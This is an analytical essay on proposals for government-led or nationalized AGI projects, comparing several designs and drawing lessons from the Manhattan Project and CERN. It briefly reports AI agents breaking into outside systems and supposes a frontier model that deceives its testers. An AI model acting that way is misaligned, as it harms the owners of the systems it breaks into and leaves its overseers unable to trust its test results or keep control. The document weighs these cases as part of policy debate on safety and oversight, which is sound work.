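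It is therefore no longer safe to say that both sides want a government-led project. Brundage, Goldstein and Salib, and some supporters of a joint laboratory have argued for one, and Forethought published its coalition plan as recently as January 2026. But the public parts of the commission's recent recommendations concentrate on chips, data and other technologies. Most of the current argument is about who should restrain the existing companies, and how firmly.

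### Public ownership as a third aim

Some of the strongest calls for the state to take over AI now come from people who belong to neither side. In an October 2026 column, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few very rich men should not own it. He mentions the jobs AI may destroy and the danger that it will kill everyone, but his main question is whether the public or the owners should rule.

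Many readers thought Ackerman was asking taxpayers to rescue the companies. He had not realized that they would have in mind France's nationalizations of the 1980s, when the government paid shareholders large sums. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replied that the owners should get nothing, and he suggested using the Defense Production Act. The commission wanted to use the same law to give AGI orders priority, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, threatened to use it against Anthropic in a contract dispute earlier in 2026. The act may not be enough for Ackerman's purpose, because it lets a president direct orders and supplies, which falls far short of seizing a company. The US Constitution also requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property.

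Ackerman also attacks a bill that Anthropic supports, which would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. He reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people. This reading is ungenerous, because a threshold for banning a product doesn't make smaller harms legal, and Amodei wants companies to stay liable for them. But the bill does let a model's owners decide whether to release it if it falls below the threshold, which is what Ackerman objects to.

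Other writers want public ownership on gentler terms. Senator Bernie Sanders would put half the stock of the major AI companies into a fund for the American people. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) supports him and would go further. If the executives are right that AI will ruin many people's livelihoods, the article argues, they can hardly complain that partial nationalization is unfair. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would have the state step in if investors lose faith in the two companies, and then align their models with democratic values instead of profit. (This Sanders is Nathan, a data scientist, and not the senator.)

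The left is divided too. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) describes AI as a weapon that employers use to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and argues that changing the owner would not alter this. A safety advocate could similarly object that a misaligned model is as dangerous in a ministry as in a company, and that a public fund that owned half of OpenAI would earn more if OpenAI grew faster. Public ownership would change who receives the profits and who appoints the managers, but the new owners would still have to decide whether to race, slow down or stop.

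### Three designs, five questions

The table uses the same five questions to compare three ways a government could lead a project: the commission's programme, the MAGIC laboratory and Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI".

| | The commission's programme | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs? | The United States, with companies as contractors | Any country that accepts the ban | The United States and eight allies, with shares for sale to others |
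| Who else may build? | Anyone | Nobody, above 10²⁴ operations | Labs in member countries, but only with permission above 10²⁷ operations |
| Who sets the pace? | The executive branch, through contracts that nobody has written | The laboratory, which must prove a model safe before building a stronger one | Mainly the United States, under a safety policy that needs two-thirds of the votes |
| Who can stop it? | Congress, by cutting off the money | The laboratory, which has to stop when it can't prove safety | The United States by its veto, and the other founders if they get their shutdown switches |
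| Who gets the benefits? | Unspecified, though contractors could presumably go on selling their models | All members, first through discoveries and later through profits | Shareholders, with a tenth of the shares set aside for well-behaved outsiders |

No row of the table has the same entry in every column. The differences would matter to, for example, a company in California that wanted to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, about five times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Under the commission's programme, the company could go ahead and might get a contract, though other contractors' priority orders could delay its chips. MAGIC's ban would prohibit the run, which is a hundred times the limit. The coalition's draft treaty would not require the company to get permission, because the run is a tenth of the size at which that requirement begins.

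Which two designs look most alike depends on what is being compared. MAGIC and the coalition plan both restrict outsiders, while the coalition plan and the commission's programme both leave Washington largely in charge of the pace. This complicates building a majority for "a government AGI project". Voting for the commission's programme does not commit a legislator to a ban, and a legislator who wants MAGIC would regard the programme without a ban as another competitor in the race.

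All three groups of supporters could still vote to fund security, which is a smaller commitment than a project. As Brundage noted, national and international projects would need much the same security investment, so legislators could approve it without agreeing on who should build AGI.

### Whether winning serves control

Many people reject the remaining premise, that the two sides have opposed aims, because they hold both aims at once. Amodei wants to slow AI down, and also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". On this view, winning the race is a way of keeping control, because a lead gives a country time to be cautious. Aschenbrenner argued that a country that is well ahead can stop to study a suspicious model, whereas a country in a close race can't.

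Anthropic argues that Chinese developers are close behind because they evade American export controls and train their models on the output of American ones. It says that if the United States and its allies stopped both practices, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic thinks this lead would be enormously advantageous and would also help in talks with Chinese experts about safety.

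The reply is that whoever has the lead will use it to go faster. Larsen and his co-authors expect that no winner will slow down alone, and Hadshar and Davidson doubted that a project founded to beat China could easily do so.

Let the leader be *T* months ahead, counted in months of the rival's normal progress. Suppose AI has made the leader's research *g* times as fast as the rival's. If the leader pauses for *t* months, its lead falls to

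*T* − *t*.

If it keeps working for those *t* months, its lead grows to

*T* + (*g* − 1)*t*.

The pause therefore makes the lead *gt* months shorter than it would be if the leader carried on. With a two-year lead, research five times as fast (*g* = 5) and a six-month pause (*t* = 6), the leader would be 18 months ahead after pausing and 48 months ahead after carrying on, a difference of 30 months.

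Whether that loss matters depends on what the leader wants. An 18-month lead is still long, so someone who only wants to stay ahead of China can easily accept the pause, while someone who wants the greatest possible advantage has given up 30 months of it. A race advocate can therefore agree with a safety advocate about the pause if they mainly fear losing, but not if they hope to dominate. The arithmetic also shows that the temptation to skip the pause is strongest when AI is doing most of the research, which is when people most need time to check its work.

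The calculation assumes that the rival keeps to its normal speed. If the rival had stolen the leader's model and could also work five times as fast, it would make 30 months' progress during the pause and overtake the leader. Security therefore matters a great deal to the view that winning serves control, because a lead gives no time for a pause if a spy can copy the model.

The two aims are therefore compatible in some circumstances and opposed in others. A mission statement can include both speed and safety without specifying which takes priority. Comparing what each proposal would have a project's leaders do when they can't have both is more useful.

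### If the rival offers a halt

Suppose an American-led project is a year ahead when China offers to stop all frontier training if the United States does the same. Inspectors from both countries are confident that neither could cheat for long.

The commission's recommendation has no provision for an offer of a mutual halt. Its stated purpose is to race to AGI and acquire it. A halt would mean giving that up, but it would also remove the danger that China gets there first. A commissioner should accept if that danger were their only concern, but refuse if they wanted American superiority for its own sake. Kuiken's preference for American democracy over the Chinese government doesn't settle whether to accept, because neither country would have AGI under a halt.

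Both the bargain Aschenbrenner hoped for and Forethought's coalition plan would reward China for stopping while the American side kept building. Under either one, China would have to trust a much stronger rival to keep its word.

MAGIC's supporters should accept at once. Their plan already requires states to forbid large training runs, and Chinese participation would remove its greatest political weakness. They would then have to persuade China that the laboratory, which would still train models, was not really an American project. Plan A is also built around such an agreement, though it would let development continue slowly and in public.

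Amodei thinks a halt is infeasible, and he gives three other reasons for rejecting one: authoritarian states must not be first, AI will bring great benefits, and people can build it safely. A halt with inspections would address his concern about authoritarian states and much of his doubt about feasibility, but not the other two reasons. He would probably propose instead that both countries slow down and let inspectors verify it.

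### If the project gains a two-year lead

Now suppose that the project is two years ahead and that its leaders have good evidence that there is no secret competitor.

The commission does not say what a lead is for. Contracts that paid companies for progress would keep paying them, and its 2024 report argued more broadly that a technological lead is valuable in itself. Aschenbrenner would spend part of the two years on alignment. Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models give researchers something useful to study. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, since researchers could not have learned much from the weaker models of the time.

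The coalition plan exists largely to create such a lead, so that its members can slow down without being overtaken. Under the draft treaty, though, the United States could use the lead to move even faster unless the safety policy prevented it. At MAGIC, the size of the lead should make no difference, because the researchers would still have to prove each model safe, however long that took.

Plan A would have the leader give up its advantage by publishing its research and letting dozens of companies catch up. A race advocate would see this as losing on purpose. Larsen and his co-authors would answer that a two-year lead in superintelligence is dangerous in anybody's hands, because the people who hold it could use it to rule everyone else. Forethought shares that fear but concludes that several governments should hold the lead. A country could not carry out both plans, even though they come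 from very similar worries. Safety advocates disagree with each other about what to do with a lead as much as they disagree with the commission.

### If the best model fails its tests

In the hardest case, the newest model deceives its testers, nobody knows how to fix it, and a rival is three months behind.

Something like this has happened to a company. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after its agents had broken into outside systems. Three days later it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. Anthropic and Google were close competitors at the time, so a developer can evidently stop when rivals are near. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because the rivals' leaders had just endorsed a slowdown and OpenAI was in the middle of a public scandal. The New York Times had also learned that executives had earlier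 dismissed employees' warnings to keep releases on schedule. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Pausing for weeks when the competitors are American companies is much easier than pausing for an unknown length of time while a hostile state is trying to catch up.

The commission's recommendation names nobody to judge whether a model is safe, so an official and a contractor would have to decide without guidance whether to stop or to deploy the model. Aschenbrenner's argument gives them little help, because it depends on a long lead and here the lead is short. Stopping might lose the country the race, and deploying a deceptive model might mean losing control of it, so they would have to judge which loss would be worse and how likely each is.

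Amodei's waiting period would be a sensible response if 90 days were enough to repair the model. It would also use up almost the whole American lead, if Raschka's gap of 93 days between published models is a fair measure. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. He wants Congress to pass three bills to do this, including the Chip Security Act. The bills could plausibly slow China over several years, but export controls don't take effect within the project's three months.

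In principle, Altman and Brockman would give up superintelligence before they gave up control. But their limits depend on the labs agreeing to them, so they would not bind a Chinese lab that had refused.

In the coalition, the other founders could block the faulty model's deployment if the treaty required six founders to agree, but perhaps not otherwise. In either case, a vague safety policy would let the United States train a replacement as fast as it liked.

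MAGIC's researchers would have to stop. Their rule has no exception for a close rival, because the ban is supposed to prevent one from emerging. The rule is strict enough for this case, but enforcement of the ban may be too weak. If a country was cheating, the members could cut off its chip supply, but that would do little about a model it was already training.

Under Plan A, by contrast, the rival would learn about the failed test. If it had built its own model with similar methods, it would have reason to look for the same fault, and both governments could hold back every company until someone found a remedy. But the rival would also learn how to build the model that failed. If it thought the tests were wrong, or was willing to take the risk, publication would have saved it three months' work, and the United States would have to decide whether to carry out its threat to destroy Chinese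 data centres.

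## Whether a project keeps the purpose it was founded for

All of these comparisons assume that a project's leaders would still follow the founding plan years later, when a rival offered a halt or a model failed its tests. If race advocates and safety advocates founded a project together, each side would rely on the other to keep the bargain. Of the two projects their proposals cite most often, the Manhattan Project continued after many of its scientists had lost their reason for joining it, while CERN still does roughly what its founders wrote into a treaty in 1953.

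### A bomb to answer Hitler's

In 1939 the Hungarian refugee physicists Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner felt responsible for warning Americans that German scientists might build an atomic bomb first, according to the Department of Energy. President Franklin Roosevelt approved uranium research that October. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that he believed the United States could not risk letting Hitler alone have such a weapon.

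That reason would disappear if Germany gave up or lost the war, but no order or law made the project depend on it. The scientists also lost their say over policy. In late 1941 Roosevelt gave the broad decisions to five men, whom the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* calls the Top Policy Group: Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall, and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. The Nuclear Museum notes that this arrangement excluded many of the people working on the technology.

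Some of the people in charge had plans for the bomb that had little to do with Germany. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, Winston Churchill wanted Britain and America to keep a monopoly on the bomb to secure the peace after the war, mainly against the Soviet Union. In August 1943 the two countries agreed that neither would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent.

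The Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued for the opposite policy, urging Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating international control (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). That September, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, the two leaders initialled a note rejecting the idea. In it they also wrote that they might use the bomb against Japan, and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities (Atomic Archive, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944).

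Roosevelt did not show the note to his advisers, so the American officials planning the bomb's future did not know what he had promised. After he died in April 1945, they had no authenticated copy, and Stimson had to ask the British for one. It came with a short covering letter from Churchill, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

### Why the scientists could not stop it

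Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos from Britain, learned in March 1944 that he and his superiors had different aims. Over dinner, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote *Rotblat Account* about 40 years later and didn't claim to remember the exact words, but the remark fits what Churchill and Groves said elsewhere.

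When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave. Security officers produced a thick file accusing him of spying. They soon conceded that it was worthless, but still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist who left on moral grounds once the German project had failed.

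Rotblat later asked other scientists why they had stayed. Most often they said they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. Any of these reasons could keep researchers at an AGI project after its original justification no longer applied.

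In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials and science administrators, to advise President Harry Truman on using the bomb and on postwar atomic policy. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* reports that on 31 May, three weeks after Germany surrendered, the committee concluded that the United States should try to keep its nuclear superiority in case international relations deteriorated. Oppenheimer and three other physicists advised the committee, but the officials made the recommendations.

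Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory objected on 11 June. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote in *The Franck Report* that fear of a German bomb had been their main motive. They expected a surprise attack on Japan to destroy the trust that an international agreement would need, and proposed showing the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island. They also argued that officials who thought an agreement was impossible should still delay revealing the bomb, because revealing it would start an arms race and a delay would give their country time to extend its lead.

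This was a shrewd attempt to find a policy that people with different aims could share. Franck and colleagues were also right that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. But the Interim Committee's scientific advisers, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), did not support them. They reported in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* that scientists disagreed, and that they themselves could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. They added that scientists had "no proprietary rights" in deciding such questions. On 21 June the committee agreed with them.

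On 17 July Szilard tried to reach Truman directly with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which argued that Germany's defeat had removed the danger of an atomic attack on America. He and 69 colleagues asked the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before the Army bombed Hiroshima. Officials later drew up lists that marked each signer as "Important" or "Not Important". Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that they used the lists to retaliate.

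The Manhattan Project's scientists had great influence while nobody else could build the bomb, but much less once it was nearly finished. By the time most of them knew that Germany was out of the race, the Army could have done without many of them. Secrecy reduced their influence further, because people who might have resigned together could not easily find out that they agreed.

The project arguably never changed its purpose. Its official aim was to help win the war, and Japan was still fighting. Churchill had been thinking about the Soviet Union since at least 1943. On this view, the scientists had mistaken their own motive for the project's. This is probably closer to the truth than the view that the generals betrayed an agreed aim, but it is no more comforting to someone considering joining a coalition, because as long as Germany might be ahead, people who wanted to deter Hitler and people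 who wanted to dominate Stalin could agree on what to do next. They found out how much they disagreed only when Germany dropped out of the race.

### Plans for control after the war

After Hiroshima, the scientists could argue in public, and they had some success. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to lead a committee on international control. Byrnes had earlier wanted to use the American monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable, but dropped that approach when the bomb did not help him in negotiations. Acheson's committee relied on a group of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. Oppenheimer was the group's leading physicist.

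Their report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium and have a monopoly on dangerous atomic work. The United States would hand over its bombs and plants in stages. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would be left with all of them if the agreement collapsed. This is the historical plan that most resembles MAGIC, although MAGIC would concentrate its work in one place.

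Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch kept much of it but rewrote parts in ways that changed its aim. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes his demand for punishments that no country could veto as his one major change. Zaidi and Dafoe point to others, including a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. Their longer list is more convincing, because the order of the steps determined who would bear the risk if the deal failed. The Soviet Union would have revealed secrets before the United States had given up much, so the Americans could have walked away early with little loss.

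He saw little risk in being inflexible because he and his associates expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades if the talks failed. Groves told officials that the Soviet Union would need about 20 years to build a bomb. His confidence came partly from a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he claimed in December 1945 had secured 97 per cent of output. Critics who did not know about this effort could not question it, and Groves won arguments by pointing out how little they knew. Zaidi and Dafoe trace Truman's belief in a long monopoly to Groves.

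Both American hawks and the Soviet Union were obstacles. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed destroying all atomic weapons first and discussing controls afterwards. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policy without outside interference. In the final vote in December 1946, ten countries supported Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to defeat it. Zaidi and Dafoe think that any one of several causes would have been enough to make it fail. By mid-1947 even Oppenheimer was urging the United States to withdraw from the talks.

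The scientists had more success in Congress. In October 1945 Truman backed the May-Johnson bill, which the Army had helped to draft. Oppenheimer and some other leading physicists found it acceptable, but many scientists in Chicago and at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee complained, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They thought the bill left the military in control of nuclear research, and Truman withdrew his support after several legislators joined them, according to the Department of Energy. Congress instead passed a bill by Senator Brien McMahon that transferred the work to a civilian commission. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

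This was a real victory, though late changes to the bill added heavy penalties for revealing secrets, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. But the civilian commission went on making bombs, so the scientists had changed who managed the American programme but not its purpose. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

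The act also broke a promise to Britain, a founding partner. In the Hyde Park note, Roosevelt had agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war until both countries chose to end it. A State Department paper describes a "new orientation" in the partnership once the bomb had worked and Japan had surrendered. Congress then cut off most of the collaboration, though few of its members knew about the promise. Britain had to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. The allies in Forethought's coalition plan could also be cut off if the United States no longer needed them. A public treaty approved by the US Senate would protect them better than a private understanding with a president, though Congress could still pass a law that conflicts with it.

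### What CERN's founders wanted

According to CERN's official history, the laboratory began with physicists who wanted to revive European science. The French Nobel laureate Louis de Broglie proposed a shared laboratory in December 1949. Six months later, the American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded UNESCO to support the idea. Eleven countries signed a first agreement in 1952, and the founding states completed a permanent convention in 1953.

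Konrad Seifert tells a more political story in an informal essay. He thinks de Broglie contributed little except his name, and gives most of the credit to Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist who wanted to do research without military involvement and to stop his colleagues leaving for America. Rabi and the US government wanted instead to tie West Germany to its neighbours, and to interest Europeans in a large laboratory without reactors, since reactors can make material for bombs.

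Seifert says his account rests on about 20 hours of research and a good deal of inference, so his claims about secret motives deserve caution. He offers no proof that the US Defense Department helped Rabi draft the UNESCO resolution. The claim that Rabi had some political purpose is easier to believe, because he said so himself. At CERN's thirtieth anniversary, he asked its scientists to see themselves as guardians of European unity who could help preserve peace. That is a much nobler aim than delaying a French bomb. If American officials did hope to prevent a French bomb, they failed, since France tested one in 1960.

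The founders didn't have to agree about any of this, because the same rules suited all of them. The convention bars CERN from work for military requirements. This gave Amaldi a laboratory free of military involvement and, if Seifert is right, gave American officials a way to keep European physicists busy with harmless work.

The convention also requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available, so a government gains little by taking control of the laboratory. Nobody at CERN could gain the kind of power Groves had, which depended on knowing things that others were not allowed to know.

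CERN has no monopoly either, so Britain and France could build nuclear weapons elsewhere without changing the laboratory's purpose or leaving it. Members can also leave with fairly little disruption. Spain withdrew in 1969 and returned in 1983, and CERN's work continued.

A laboratory that trained frontier AI models would find CERN's rules very hard to copy. If it published its model weights, anyone could use its most dangerous systems. A ban on military work would achieve little if a model that writes ordinary software could also plan a cyberattack. A plan like MAGIC needs the laboratory to have a monopoly, so a member that wanted something different could not pursue it elsewhere and would have to fight for control of the laboratory. A centre that did only safety research could follow CERN's example much more closely, though it might still have to keep some findings secret.

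### Gibbons on the nuclear comparison

Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons have crowded out other comparisons and are pushing AI policy in the wrong direction. Her examples include the congressional commission's 2024 recommendation and a remark by Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She thinks people have paid too little attention to three parts of the nuclear comparison: who commands the technology, what safety means, and the idea of a Manhattan Project. In her view, a closer look at them shows that the government needs time to deal with AI's many threats.

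Gibbons notes that an American president can order a nuclear attack alone. The head of an AI company can also decide alone to release a model that might harm millions of people, but the harm would come later, when other people used the model to attack power grids or develop biological weapons. No government has ever offered nuclear weapons to the public. Gibbons still finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility.

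Other critics focus on ownership. A writer in the South China Morning Post contrasts the Manhattan Project, which the American state owned, with the Genesis Mission, in which the state is more like a tenant of the technology companies. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, emphasises the private money behind AI and cites a colleague's point that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

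Today's AI researchers can take their objections to a competitor or a newspaper, which scientists at Los Alamos could not do. They would lose much of this freedom if a government merged the AI companies into one secret project, so the story of Rotblat and Szilard is a better guide to such a project than to the present industry.

Commercial use makes a project harder to stop. In 1945 Franck and colleagues expected people to argue that taxpayers should get a return on the money spent on the bomb. An AGI project would also have customers who relied on its models and, in some designs, shareholders who expected a profit. If its founders had agreed to stop once the danger from a rival had passed, all these people would have a reason to ask for an exception.

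Of the Manhattan Project's lessons, the one about controlling materials applies least well to AGI. Even Groves could not keep uranium from the Soviet Union for long, and a country that has uranium still needs large plants to turn it into a bomb. But a thief who copies a model's weights needs only enough computers to run it. A project could therefore keep to a cautious purpose while somebody else used its technology for the opposite one.

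*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons. The events of 1946 give this some support, since Congress passed a law ten months after receiving the first bill, while the talks at the United Nations achieved nothing. But the American law did not slow the arms race, which only an agreement with the Soviet Union could have done.

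### Rules that hold a purpose in place

CERN's founders fixed several things that Roosevelt and his advisers had left open or kept secret:

| | Manhattan Project | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the purpose? | In secret orders and private agreements | In a public treaty |
| Who can change it? | The president, with a few advisers | The member states, all of which must accept an amendment |
| Who knows enough to object? | A few officials, since most staff knew only their own part | Anyone who reads the published results |
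| What can an objector do? | Write to a superior, or resign without explaining why | Vote, refuse an amendment, or leave |

The requirement that every state accept an amendment is the strongest of these, because it prevents a majority from redefining the project after the minority has contributed money and scientists. But a fixed purpose is not enough if members disagree about when they have achieved it. If the Manhattan Project's founders had written "to deter a German bomb" into law, officials could have argued in 1945 that the law did not forbid other uses.

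A better rule would specify what happens when the original reason for the project disappears. Suppose a project has a board of nine and its rival drops out. Five members want to continue and four want to stop. The project would continue if ending it took a majority vote, but it would end if renewing it took six votes. Forethought's plan includes a similar provision, a deadline for replacing the treaty after AGI, though its members may by then have less bargaining power than Intelsat's partners had.

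Both the scientists and the British had more bargaining power before the bomb worked than after. Safety advocates who join an AGI project to make it cautious would therefore be wise to settle who can stop it, and on what evidence, before they contribute the research that makes it succeed.

Rules that are hard to change can also preserve a bad decision. Seifert complains that CERN's leaders want more than $20 billion for another accelerator when Europe could put its scientists to better use. For an AGI project, such a mistake could be much more serious. If the members had bound themselves to develop AI slowly and then discovered that China was cheating, a single government could block a response.

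Two cases can't show how much the rules themselves achieved, and these two also differed in other ways. The Manhattan Project was a secret wartime weapons programme run by one country, while CERN is a peacetime laboratory shared by many. CERN might have kept its purpose under much weaker rules, because nobody had much to gain by changing it. The Atomic Development Authority would have been a better test, because it would have applied strict rules to a technology that every great power wanted, but governments never created it. That failure suggests states accept strict rules most readily when they give up little by doing so.

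Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early atomic years are a single case, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how people made their decisions instead of relying on how events turned out. The Manhattan Project alone is enough to disprove the idea that people who start a project together will go on wanting the same thing. It is much less certain whether a treaty as strict as CERN's would hold an AGI project to its purpose, because no government has ever kept such a promise about a technology it thought could decide a war.
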